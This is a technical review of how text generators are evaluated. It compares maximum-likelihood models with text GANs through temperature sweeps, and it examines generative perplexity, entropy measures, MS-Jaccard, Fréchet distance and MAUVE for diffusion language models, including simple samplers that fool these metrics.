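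At the other end, they lowered the temperature to 0 but did not plot the whole curve. For news text, one of their diversity measures was the reverse language-model score, which tests how well a new model trained on the samples predicts real text. They ended the curve where the new model did no better than a unigram model, which predicts words only from how common they are. The maximum-likelihood model reached that point at a temperature below 0.5, where it had severely collapsed.

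For the synthetic task and for BLEU, they stopped once the gap between maximum likelihood and the GANs was clear. That stopping rule is weaker because it depends on the result, and readers can't see whether the gap would have narrowed farther along the curve.

### Maximum likelihood against text GANs

A weak GAN would have made the comparison unconvincing, and Caccia and colleagues found that most official text GAN programs were prone to extreme mode collapse. They therefore built their own by adding improvements from several papers to SeqGAN, including rewards for every token, a discriminator that shares its internal features with the generator, an entropy bonus, and alternating adversarial and maximum-likelihood training. They ran 300 trials to find the best combination of features and settings. The maximum-likelihood model used the same code with adversarial training switched off and had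 only one-sixth as many trials.

Their GAN did better than the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN on the synthetic task, where they measured quality with oracle NLL and diversity with held-out NLL. Maximum likelihood still beat all three at every level of diversity. The best versions of their GAN used the smallest learning rate and a lot of maximum-likelihood pretraining, so adversarial training worked best when it changed the original model least.

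CoT, which trains a generator to minimise an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, performed about as well as maximum likelihood on the synthetic task but worse on real text. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) also found that the two performed similarly on synthetic data. It added oracle NLL to held-out NLL and reported each model's lowest total over a range of temperatures, which was 16.28 for maximum likelihood, 16.32 for CoT and 18.44 for SeqGAN. The total still partly rewards low entropy, but choosing the best temperature for each model makes the comparison fairer than using a single temperature for all of them.

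For real text, Caccia and colleagues used the EMNLP 2017 News collection. Maximum likelihood did better on both pairs of measures, BLEU with Self-BLEU, and a language-model score with the reverse language-model score. It also beat FM-GAN, a text GAN trained without reinforcement learning, even though Caccia and colleagues used the best model FM-GAN's creators could supply.

The BLEU comparison is less complete than the others. The results for SeqGAN, LeakGAN, RankGAN and MaliGAN came from an earlier survey that gave one pair of scores per model, so these models appear as single points instead of curves. If a point is behind the maximum-likelihood curve, the GAN performs worse than the maximum-likelihood model at that setting, but its results at other temperatures are unknown.

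Montahaei and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2019 by training SeqGAN, RankGAN, MaliGAN and a maximum-likelihood model on captions, news, film reviews and oracle sequences, then sampling each at temperatures from about 0.3 to 5. Maximum likelihood again had the best results, followed on news by MaliGAN, then RankGAN, then SeqGAN. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's points, which could hide small crossings.

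Their oracle results also show how a quality-only score can reverse the ranking. These are totals for sequences of 20 tokens at a temperature of 1, and lower is better in every column:

| Model | Oracle NLL | Held-out NLL | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 167.0 | 141.9 | 7.1 |
| MaliGAN | 168.1 | 146.3 | 8.5 |
| SeqGAN | 163.2 | 155.4 | 10.1 |
| RankGAN | 166.8 | 160.4 | 12.1 |

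The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two distributions overlap and is zero when they are identical. SeqGAN has the best oracle NLL, but the maximum-likelihood model is closest to the oracle by this distance.

### Where the GANs' better samples came from

Caccia and colleagues saw their GAN's held-out NLL jump at the start of adversarial training, and interpreted this as a sign that the training removes entropy from an already good model. The samples then look better, so researchers who check only quality conclude that the GAN has improved on maximum likelihood. Sampling from the maximum-likelihood model at a lower temperature would have given them equally good samples with more variety.

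A model can get worse at predicting real text without becoming less varied, so the jump doesn't measure entropy directly. Caccia and colleagues left open whether adversarial training changes what the model has learned or merely reduces its entropy inefficiently. The sweep supports their practical conclusion in either case, because the GAN produced lower-quality text at matched diversity.

They also took the results as evidence that exposure bias is not the main cause of poor samples. If errors built up over a sentence, maximum likelihood should have done worst on long news sentences, but it still beat the GANs there. This shows only that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of training GANs on text.

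### Cooling each token or the whole text

A temperature sweep changes the probabilities of one token at a time. A joint temperature instead changes the probabilities of complete texts, taking account of how each opening can continue. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* with a text that starts with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, one ending has a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, while after B both endings are equally likely.

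| Text | Original probability | Each token at 0.5 | Whole text at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with its unlikely ending | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| A with its likely ending | 0.400 | 0.471 | 0.542 |
| B with its first ending | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| B with its second ending | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.212 |

No per-token temperature can make A more likely than B, because the two are equally probable when the program chooses between them. A joint temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.576, because A leads to the most probable text.

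In general, according to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a joint temperature favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations, while a per-token temperature favours tokens that lead to many improbable ones. The gap is larger in another two-token example, from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), where a per-token temperature of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.308 to answers that start with an uncertain token, compared with 0.213 for a joint temperature.

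Zhang and colleagues prove that a joint temperature gives the best possible trade-off between entropy and average log-probability under the original model. The gain over cooling each token separately may be small. In the example with A and B, sampling each token at temperature 0.5 gives an entropy of 1.15 nats and an average negative log-likelihood of 1.192. A joint temperature of about 0.57 gives the same entropy and lowers the average to 1.188.

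Applying a joint temperature exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, which is impractical for real sentences. Caccia and colleagues tried two methods that come closer to it than per-token cooling does:

- Generator rejection sampling produces complete sentences and keeps only those whose probability under the model is above a threshold. A higher threshold means higher quality and less variety.
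- Stochastic beam search keeps several unfinished sentences at once. With a beam size of 3, it draws three next words for each of three unfinished sentences and keeps the three most probable of the nine results.

Rejection sampling and beam search both gave a slightly better trade-off than temperature on the language-model scores. Rejection sampling matched temperature when the output was diverse and did better as diversity fell, but it became exponentially slower as the threshold rose. The beam size in beam search must be a whole number, and going from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3 changed the output so much that the curve had large gaps. The maximum-likelihood model still beat the GAN when both used these methods, so using temperature to control diversity doesn't explain its lead.

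Human ratings did not favor more probable text, unlike the language model's scores. Zhang and colleagues approximated a joint temperature with their own rejection sampling method, which also discarded the most probable texts because these tend to be repetitive. They used it and three other methods to continue 48 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-2, and collected more than 38,000 paired ratings. Text from the joint-temperature approximation consistently received the lowest ratings at matched entropy. Using a single cut-off for all prompts may have contributed, since it removed nearly half the samples for some prompts and almost none for others. Because the study used prompts, its result may not fully apply to unconditional generation.

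The other three methods, nucleus sampling, top-k sampling and temperature, all chose one token at a time. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable words that together reach a set share of the probability, and top-k sampling only from the k most probable words. Readers rated the three methods about equally at high entropy, but at low entropy nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k sampling and then temperature. A temperature sweep may therefore underestimate the quality a model can reach at low diversity. Nguyen extended the idea by varying the settings for nucleus and top-k sampling instead of temperature, which produced 57 combinations of model and setting.

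Some generators also have randomness that temperature can't remove. FM-GAN adds random noise to each sentence before it picks the first word, so its output still varied at a temperature of 0. Caccia and colleagues had to reduce the noise as well to cover enough of the range.

### What the curves leave undecided

Montahaei and colleagues object that a temperature sweep gives no single number, so researchers have to inspect the whole curve. Caccia and colleagues suggest using the area under the curve when one number is necessary. But the area doesn't show whether two curves cross, so a model that is much better at low diversity and slightly worse at high diversity could have the same area as one with steady results. The area also depends on where researchers end the curves.

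A sweep is also only as reliable as the two measures it plots. *Training language GANs from Scratch* tested a 5-gram model, which picks each word based on only the four before it. The model scored 0.207 on BLEU-5 and 0.197 on Self-BLEU-5, while real news scored 0.207 on both. It therefore appears next to real text on the chart, although its sentences read very poorly.

The same paper introduced ScratchGAN, a text GAN that learns without any maximum-likelihood training. It uses large batches of samples to make the learning signal less noisy and gives a reward for every token. In temperature sweeps, the measures disagreed about whether it was better than maximum likelihood:

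- ScratchGAN was slightly ahead on Fréchet embedding distance. This measure turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compares the averages and spread of those numbers for real and generated text.
- It was behind on the language-model and reverse language-model scores, which suggested that the maximum-likelihood samples were more diverse.
- It came much closer to maximum likelihood on BLEU and Self-BLEU than earlier text GANs had, but did not catch up.

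ScratchGAN also had a held-out perplexity of 154 on news, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood. The ScratchGAN paper points out that perplexity favours maximum likelihood, and that the language-model scores may too. It concludes that ScratchGAN gives up some consistency between neighbouring words for slightly better consistency across the sentence.

The Fréchet measure had a bias in the other direction, because the researchers used it to choose their best GAN. The lead also disappeared in a later comparison. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *TaylorGAN*, ran ScratchGAN's published code and compared it with their own GAN and several others on news. Lower is better in every column:

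| Source of the sentences | Fréchet distance from training text | Fréchet distance from validation text | Language-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.0050 | 0.0120 | 3.22 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0100 | 0.0194 | 3.43 |
| RelGAN | 0.0462 | 0.0408 | 3.49 |
| ScratchGAN, large batches | 0.0153 | 0.0194 | 4.46 |
| TaylorGAN | 0.0105 | 0.0149 | 4.02 |
| SeqGAN | 0.1234 | 0.1422 | 6.09 |

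ScratchGAN only tied with maximum likelihood on validation text and did worse on training text. RelGAN nearly matched maximum likelihood on the language-model score, which measures quality, but its Fréchet distance from validation text was twice as large.

### Later text GANs

TaylorGAN estimates how the discriminator's score would change if a generated sentence contained a different word, so each sample provides more information for training. It scored better than maximum likelihood on validation text in the table above, but the same measure was also used to choose which version to keep. In a temperature sweep measuring BLEU and Self-BLEU, it came close to maximum likelihood but did not surpass it. An entropy bonus was important to its coverage of real text, and without it, held-out perplexity rose from 72 to 310.

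*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to report a text GAN that beat maximum likelihood over a whole BLEU and Self-BLEU curve. Scialom and colleagues argue that ordinary sampling during training produces too many odd sentences, which makes the discriminator's feedback unreliable for the sentences that matter most. Their method draws training sentences at a low temperature, such as 0.3, and weights each one to correct for how often it would appear at a temperature of 1. They note that without the weights the network would just rescale its scores, which is consistent with what Caccia and colleagues found in their 30 GANs.

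Scialom and colleagues started both the GAN and its maximum-likelihood baseline from T5-small, a pretrained language model, so they measured the GAN's gain against a stronger baseline than the models in earlier papers. On the same news data, a GAN trained at the usual temperature of 1 was still worse than maximum likelihood at every point. These results are good evidence that adversarial training can help when researchers control how it samples, but the evidence for unconditional text comes from one dataset and two n-gram measures.

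*Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) started from the same kind of T5 model and found that GANs still needed a carefully tuned learning-rate schedule. Without one, they deteriorated from the first pass through the data and ended up performing well below maximum-likelihood training. The paper's own method weights each batch so that no such schedule is needed, and it performed about as well as the GANs that had one.

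Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, also used large pretrained models, with GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the discriminator. They compared the GAN with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and over three training runs. The GAN had a clearly better curve on image captions, but the two models did not differ significantly on news. They used the training corpus as the BLEU references, so phrases copied from the 10,000 training captions could have raised either model's scores.

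Wu and colleagues then asked people to compare samples from the two models. On captions, raters preferred the GAN 31.2% of the time and the maximum-likelihood model 27.6% of the time, a difference that was not significant. On news, they preferred each model 44.2% of the time.

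## Generative perplexity and the evaluation of diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to reverse a process that gradually destroys text. In masked diffusion, the process replaces more and more tokens with a blank called a mask, and a network learns to predict the missing tokens. To generate text, the program starts with only masks and fills in some at each step. Continuous diffusion instead turns each token into a list of numbers and adds random noise to the numbers, and the network learns to remove the noise. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, dates the first attempts at discrete diffusion for text, which includes masking, to 2021 and the first continuous models to 2022. Both kinds work on many positions at once, so they could be faster than autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from left to right.

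Computing the exact probability of a text is easy for an autoregressive model but usually impractical for a diffusion model, because many different paths lead to the same text. A masked model that reveals one token per step can produce a given 20-token text in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and the text's probability is an average over all of them. Researchers can instead compute an upper limit on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), but Pynadath and colleagues note that the gap between this limit and the true value is unknown and differs between kinds of model. Suppose one model has a true value of 3.0 nats per token and a limit of 3.4, while another has a true value of 3.1 and a limit of 3.2. The second model looks better, although the first has the lower true value. Held-out NLL is therefore unreliable for comparing diffusion models, and most researchers score generated samples instead.

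### GPT-2 in place of the oracle

The usual score is generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the samples are to a fixed language model, typically OpenAI's GPT-2 large:

GenPPL = exp( −E_{x∼G} [ (1/(L − 1)) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ] )

Here x is a text of L tokens from the generator G, p is GPT-2's probability for the next token, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Apart from the exponential and the missing first token, this is oracle NLL per token with GPT-2 as the oracle. Real web text scores about 17, the same as if each next token were one of 17 to which GPT-2 gave equal probability. Like oracle NLL, the score is best for a generator that repeats one very predictable text.

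GPT-2 is a natural choice because most of these models train on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. But GPT-2 only approximates the distribution of that text, so a generator whose samples have lower perplexity than real text hasn't necessarily lost variety.

Papers also differ in how they average over texts. Franca and Tong average the negative log-likelihoods and then take the exponential, while *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes a perplexity for each text and averages those. For two texts with negative log-likelihoods of 2 and 4 nats per token, the first method gives a perplexity of 20.1 and the second gives 31.0.

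### A rounding limit that improved the scores

Early papers on masked diffusion reported that it could beat autoregressive models on generative perplexity if the sampler took enough steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, reproduced this result and read the samples. The diffusion models overtook the autoregressive one at about 2,000 steps. Near 50,000 steps their perplexity fell below 15, but one sample from a 50,000-step run consisted mostly of the word "lane".

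More steps should make the sampler follow the trained model more closely. Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to how the program draws a token. It adds a random bonus to each candidate's log-probability and picks the highest total. The bonus is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. In theory the bonus has no upper limit, but with 32-bit numbers the largest u below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the bonus cannot exceed 16.6. With 64-bit numbers the maximum is 36.7.

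An improbable word needs a very large bonus to be chosen, so the limit affects improbable words most. Adding steps makes this worse, because the position can also stay masked, and each word's chance of appearing in any one step shrinks as the number of steps grows. Zheng and colleagues derived a formula for the distorted probabilities. It implies that in the first of 50,000 steps on the usual schedule, a word the network gives a probability of 0.1 has about 97% of the chance of appearing that it should have, while a word with a probability of 0.001 has about 5%. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, even though the temperature setting is unchanged.

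To confirm the cause, they generated eight samples with each of three versions of the sampler, using 2,048 steps:

| Sampler | Generative perplexity | Within-text unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 31.2 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit numbers | 126.1 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit numbers, with the bonus limited as in 32-bit | 28.6 | 5.12 |

The comparison used only eight samples, but the perplexities differ by a factor of four, and imposing the limit on the 64-bit sampler reproduces the low score. In larger tests with the corrected sampler, masked diffusion models had a perplexity of about 100, compared with less than 40 for an autoregressive model of the same design. The autoregressive model still did better when Zheng and colleagues lowered the diffusion model's temperature. They note that text may favour autoregressive models because it has a natural left-to-right order.

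### Within-text unigram entropy as a safeguard

After this discovery, more researchers began to report entropy beside perplexity. The table's last column counts how often each token occurs in a text, turns the counts into shares, and computes the entropy of those shares:

H_uni = −Σ p̂(w) log p̂(w)

Here p̂(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w, and researchers average the result over all the generated texts. "The cat sat on the mat" contains "the" twice and four other words once each, so its entropy is 1.56 nats. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of 0, and a text of 1,024 different tokens has an entropy of 6.93.

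Pynadath and colleagues found a mean of 5.43 and a median of 5.47 on the OpenWebText validation set. Most texts fell between 5.2 and 5.7, which they propose as a reasonable range for comparing models. For a stricter comparison, they suggest the range that covers the middle half of the texts, 5.37 to 5.55.

Text with an entropy in this range can still be unreadable. In *UNIFUSION* (2026), the diffusion model DiffuGPT-S had an entropy of 5.51 at only 16 steps, but its perplexity was 494 and its output looked like noise. The two metrics are therefore used together, with perplexity meant to detect noise and entropy meant to detect repetition.

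### Repetition that lowers perplexity

Entropy catches a text that repeats one word much more easily than a text that repeats phrases, because phrases can recur while the word counts stay fairly even. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Low Perplexity Is Repetition*, studied this problem in ELF, a family of continuous diffusion models with very low generative perplexity. For each text, they measured the share of four-word runs that duplicate an earlier run in the same text. Among 1,000 BBC articles, 95% had a share of no more than 1.92%. They used this figure as a limit and recalculated perplexity from only the generated texts below it:

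| Source | Median repetition | Texts below the limit | Perplexity, all texts | Perplexity, texts below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B (105 million parameters) | 6.83% | 7% | 19.5 | 27.7 |
| ELF-M (342 million) | 1.89% | 51% | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| ELF-L (652 million) | 1.66% | 56% | 24.0 | 26.2 |
| BBC articles | 0.00% | 95% | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The smallest model, ELF-B, drops from first to last among the three. The rise in its perplexity from 19.5 to 27.7 is large, but the new order is less certain because it depends on gaps of one or two points, and only about 70 of ELF-B's 1,000 texts were below the limit. Those texts may also be unusual in ways other than their lack of repetition.

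Zhang and colleagues traced the repetition to self-conditioning, which gives the network its previous estimate of the finished text as an extra input at every step. If that estimate contains a repeated phrase, further repetition becomes more likely. When they raised the strength of self-conditioning from zero to full in ELF-B, median repetition rose from 0% to 6.83% and perplexity fell from 97.5 to 19.5.

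Part of that improvement was real. Among the texts below the limit, perplexity fell from 97.5 to 27.7, which is nearly four-fifths of the full improvement on a logarithmic scale. In a later version of the paper, the average score from a grammar classifier was 52 out of 100 without feedback and 80 with it. Self-conditioning seems to make the text more fluent but also more repetitive, and perplexity combines the two effects in one number.

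They also reduced the repetition by comparing the feedback in repetitive and non-repetitive runs and subtracting the average difference during generation. This cut ELF-B's median repetition to 2.11% but raised its perplexity to 27.4, so a researcher who chose by perplexity alone would reject the change. The later version of the paper reports that, at one setting, mean repetition within texts fell from 7.2% to 1.9%, but the texts resembled one another more, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.29 to 0.36.

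### Comparing perplexity–entropy curves

Pynadath and colleagues see perplexity and unigram entropy as stand-ins for the two parts of a KL divergence. Generative perplexity is the exponential of a cross-entropy, so with every quantity measured per token,

GenPPL = exp( KL(G‖P) + H(G) )

where G is the generator and P is GPT-2. If the generator's entropy falls by δ and its divergence stays the same, perplexity falls by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.3 nats, for example, would turn a perplexity of 40 into 29.6. A small difference in entropy can therefore decide a comparison, even when both models' entropies look normal.

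Researchers cannot directly measure H(G), the entropy of whole texts divided by their length, and they cannot use the value of unigram entropy in its place. In Franca and Tong's measurements, real text has a perplexity of 17.1 and a unigram entropy of 5.48. Using unigram entropy as H(G) would give a divergence of ln 17.1 − 5.48 = −2.64 nats, but a divergence cannot be negative. The two entropies also don't necessarily change by the same amount. In the 32-bit experiment, unigram entropy was lower by 0.49, which would correspond to a factor of 1.6 in perplexity, but the actual factor was 4.0. Pynadath and colleagues need only the weaker condition that the generator with the higher unigram entropy also has the higher true entropy.

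They recommend sampling each model at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy, much as Caccia and colleagues did with BLEU and Self-BLEU. If two models have the same entropy, the one with the lower perplexity is closer to GPT-2's distribution. The interactive version of their article includes an example with three diffusion models, each using 128 steps:

| Model | Perplexity at one setting | Entropy at that setting | Perplexity at an entropy of 5.432 |
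|---|---|---|---|
| Duo | 27.4 | 4.83 | 57.3 |
| MDLM | 43.8 | 5.30 | 60.6 |
| CANDI | 44.8 | 5.25 | 67.0 |

Duo's lead over MDLM shrinks from 16.4 points to 3.3 once the entropies match. By changing the temperatures, Pynadath and colleagues could produce completely different rankings of the same three models. They describe the entropies in those comparisons as similar, but in one eight-step comparison they ranged from 5.07 to 5.89. The curves also cross, so Duo does best when all three models match the entropy of real text, but CANDI has the highest entropy when they all match the perplexity of about 17.5 that an autoregressive model gets on real text.

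Sometimes the curves do not cover the same range. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tried to compare its model with ELF at the data's entropy of 5.44. In ELF, temperature affects only the final conversion of numbers into tokens, so the researchers varied its guidance strength instead. None of the 15 settings brought ELF up to 5.44, so they could not make the comparison at that entropy.

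### The assumption behind the curves

The method assumes that GPT-2 is a good proxy for real text, that generative perplexity ranks generators by their true cross-entropy, and that unigram entropy ranks them by their true entropy. Pynadath and colleagues consider the first two assumptions easy to accept and defend the third in two steps.

They argue that unigram entropy, the entropy of the words within a text, approximates the entropy across texts at each position, averaged over all positions. The sum of these position entropies is at least the entropy of whole texts, because knowing the earlier words can only reduce uncertainty about the next one. A lower unigram entropy would therefore mean a lower ceiling on the entropy of whole texts.

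But a lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a lower value. One generator could have a ceiling of 5.4 and a true entropy of 2, while another has a ceiling of 5.3 and a true entropy of 3. A more serious problem is that the first step assumes the variety within one text reflects the variety across texts. A generator that always prints the same varied text has high unigram entropy but zero entropy at each position.

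The assumption is more plausible for one model at several temperatures, since lowering the temperature usually reduces both kinds of variety. Pynadath and colleagues also say their method would work with a better entropy estimate if one became available.

### Four samplers without a trained model

Franca and Tong tested the pair of scores with four programs that have no trained parameters. The programs make text predictable by using common words, regular patterns, or both:

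- Top-k draws each token independently from the k most common tokens in the training data, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-k draws the first half of a text in the same way and then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again from the top when the list ends. Every text it produces is identical.
- Phrase bank-m strings together random five-token phrases from the m most common in the training data.

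None of the four can write a coherent passage. These are their scores on texts of 1,024 tokens, beside those of real text and four trained models:

| Source | Generative perplexity | Within-text unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 |
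| ELF-M (diffusion) | 22.0 | 5.20 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 |

Periodic-400 has low perplexity because only its first 400 tokens are hard to predict. The other 624 repeat them in the same order, which GPT-2 can easily predict. Its measured entropy is high because it uses 400 different tokens almost equally often. It beats the autoregressive model on both numbers, so under the third assumption it should be closer to GPT-2's distribution. But its true entropy is zero, so its divergence is ln 19.6 = 2.98 nats per token. The autoregressive model would have a smaller divergence as long as its true entropy exceeded 0.59 nats per token, which is very low for an ordinary language model.

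An entropy range of 5.2 to 5.7 would exclude Periodic-400, whose entropy is too high, but a shorter list can fall within it. Franca and Tong varied the length and found lists with entropies from 5.18 to 5.64 and perplexities from 4.73 to 7.14, far lower than that of real text. The periodic sampler therefore has a good curve too, so comparing whole curves doesn't help. On LM1B, a collection of separate news sentences, Periodic-64 had a perplexity of 29.4, while the best trained model had 72.1.

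The other three samplers are less convincing. Top-64 and the phrase bank have entropies well below that of real text, so the safeguard works on them. Mirror-5000's entropy is at the edge of the normal range, and it beats several trained diffusion models on perplexity, but not the autoregressive model.

The samplers show only that bad text can pass the test, and no researcher would publish a word list as a language model. CoBit-M is a more practical concern because it is a trained diffusion model. Its perplexity and entropy both look excellent, but its Self-BLEU is 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text, so its outputs share far more wording with one another than real texts do.

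### Position-wise entropy

To detect this kind of collapse, Franca and Tong propose position-wise entropy, which compares the same position in different texts:

H_pos = (1/L) × Σₜ H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the distribution of tokens at position t across all the generated texts. In the earlier example, generator A printed "the cat sat on the mat" three times, while generator B printed three different sentences. All of these sentences have six words with one word repeated, so both generators have a within-text entropy of 1.56. Their position-wise entropies differ:

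| Position | Generator A | Generator B | Entropy for A | Entropy for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, the, the | the, a, the | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | cat, cat, cat | cat, dog, bird | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3 | sat, sat, sat | sat, ran, sang | 0 | 1.10 |
| 4 | on, on, on | in, in, on | 0 | 0.64 |
| 5 | the, the, the | the, a, the | 0 | 0.64 |
| 6 | mat, mat, mat | park, tree, mat | 0 | 1.10 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.87 |

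Periodic-400 also scores 0. A generator that alternates between two documents can reach the best trade-off between perplexity and within-text entropy, but it scores at most ln 2 = 0.69 on this measure because no position has more than two different tokens. The measure is less sensitive to milder collapse, because a generator that repeats a few hundred documents can still have many different tokens at each position.

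The true entropy of whole texts would be a better check, but Franca and Tong explain that nobody can estimate it from a normal number of samples. Practically all of 1,024 long texts will differ, so a simple count gives ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats per text whether the generator could produce thousands of texts or billions. Position-wise entropy needs only the token counts at each position, and multiplying it by the text length gives an upper limit on the true entropy. The estimate still depends on the number of samples, so researchers must use the same number for every model.

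Mirror gets around this check. At each position it has the same distribution of tokens as a program that draws every token independently, so its position-wise entropy is just as high. But its second half contains nothing new, so its true entropy is only half as large. Franca and Tong also tried dividing generative perplexity by exp(H_pos), to remove the advantage of printing the same text every time. Mirror's adjusted score was better than that of any trained diffusion model in their comparison.

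They therefore recommend reporting position-wise entropy beside within-text entropy, together with measures that compare the whole collection of outputs with real text.

### What papers reported in autumn 2026

Practice had changed only partly by October 2026. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still measured quality with GPT-2 large perplexity and diversity with unigram entropy, computing both from 512 samples per setting.

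*RangeSWA* (2026), which extends diffusion models to texts of up to 8,000 tokens, added the share of repeated four-word runs as a metric. It also flagged any ELF setting with an average entropy below 5.0, so that a low perplexity would not hide repetitive output. Counting repeated runs would expose Periodic-400, since about 61% of its four-token runs duplicate earlier ones. But a generator that printed the same well-written article every time could still go undetected, because that article could have a low perplexity, a normal entropy and hardly any repeated phrases.

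*The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) calculated entropy from all the generated texts together. This pooled entropy can't detect a model that repeats the same article, because a thousand copies of an article have the same word frequencies as one copy. But the paper also reported MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. LangFlow, a continuous diffusion model, did well on both MAUVE and generative perplexity, although 7.33% of its four-token runs were repeats, compared with 0.03% for a simple baseline. The baseline scored poorly on MAUVE for longer texts despite its low repetition.

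## Comparing the whole collection of outputs with real text

To penalize repetition across outputs, several researchers compare the collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. A thousand copies of one article would score poorly, however good the article is, because real articles differ from one another.

### Matching n-gram frequencies

The simplest of these measures is MS-Jaccard, which Montahaei and colleagues built from n-gram counts. For each n-gram g, the program computes C(g), the average number of times g occurs per sentence, in the generated set S and in the real set R. It then divides the overlap by the combined total:

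scoreₙ = Σ min(C(g, S), C(g, R)) / Σ max(C(g, S), C(g, R))

MS-Jaccard-N is the geometric mean of the scores for n = 1 to N, and higher is better. The denominator rises but the numerator does not when the generator overuses an n-gram or never produces one that appears in the real text.

In the earlier example with three real sentences, generator A printed "the cat sat on the mat" three times. Its word and word-pair scores are 8/28 and 5/25, which give an MS-Jaccard-2 of 0.24. Generator B, which printed three different sentences, scores 18/18 and 13/17, which give 0.87. Unlike backward BLEU, MS-Jaccard depends on how often each phrase appears, so the generator that printed 997 copies of the cat sentence and one copy of each of B's sentences also gets 0.24, although its backward BLEU was 0.96.

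On image captions, RankGAN scored higher than the maximum-likelihood model on BLEU-5 but lower on MS-Jaccard-5 (0.147 against 0.210). As with Self-BLEU, the target is the score of real text, and training captions scored only 0.306. Montahaei and colleagues found that MS-Jaccard-4 at a temperature of 1 almost always ranked models in the same order as a full temperature sweep, which takes far more work. But like BLEU, MS-Jaccard cannot detect a sentence that changes topic between familiar phrases.

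### Fréchet distance between embeddings

The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spread of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts:

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average embeddings of real and generated text. Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariance matrices of those embeddings, which describe how much each number in an embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better.

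When each text's embedding is a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose every sports report has an embedding of −1, every weather report has +1, and real text contains equal shares of both. Real text then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that repeats one weather report has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its distance from real text is 1 + 1 = 2.

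The formula is exact only if the embeddings follow a normal distribution. Suppose a generator puts half its texts at 0 and a quarter each at −1.41 and 1.41. Its distance is 0 because it has the same mean and spread as the real text, even though it writes neither sports nor weather reports.

Cífka and colleagues believed they were the first to apply this distance to generated text, in April 2018. They compared 10,000 generated sentences with 10,000 real ones using InferSent, a network that turns a sentence into 4,096 numbers. When Semeniuta and colleagues removed topics from real text, the distance detected the loss about as well with two other embedding networks as with InferSent. The distance also rose when they deleted many words, while BLEU barely changed. When they swapped words, BLEU changed more than the distance did. They suspected InferSent was the cause. It keeps only the largest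 value of each feature across the sentence, so it may lose track of word order.

The Fréchet distance also separated two generators with almost equal BLEU-4 scores. An ordinary language model scored 0.204 and a GAN scored 0.197, but their Fréchet distances were 0.273 and 1.464. One of the GAN's sentences began "a young woman is sitting on a into into".

Montahaei and colleagues used features from BERT, a pretrained language model, and took the square root of the formula. RankGAN's distance on captions was 3.57, compared with 1.97 for maximum likelihood and 0.46 for real training captions. These values can't be compared with those of Semeniuta and colleagues, who used a different network and didn't take the square root. *Training language GANs from Scratch* notes that the distance can be sensitive to sentence length, so its experiments matched the lengths of generated and real sentences.

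### MAUVE

A Fréchet distance does not reveal whether a generator writes implausible text or leaves out plausible text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, start from these two errors. KL(Q‖P) measures the first and KL(P‖Q) the second, where Q is the generator and P is human text. Because either divergence can be infinite, MAUVE compares both distributions with a mixture of the two. The computation has five steps:

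1. GPT-2 large turns every real and generated text into an embedding.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts all the embeddings together into k clusters of similar texts.
3. The program counts what share of the real texts and what share of the generated texts fall in each cluster. These shares stand in for P and Q.
4. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, it forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and computes KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R).
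5. It plots each pair as the point (exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R))). MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve.

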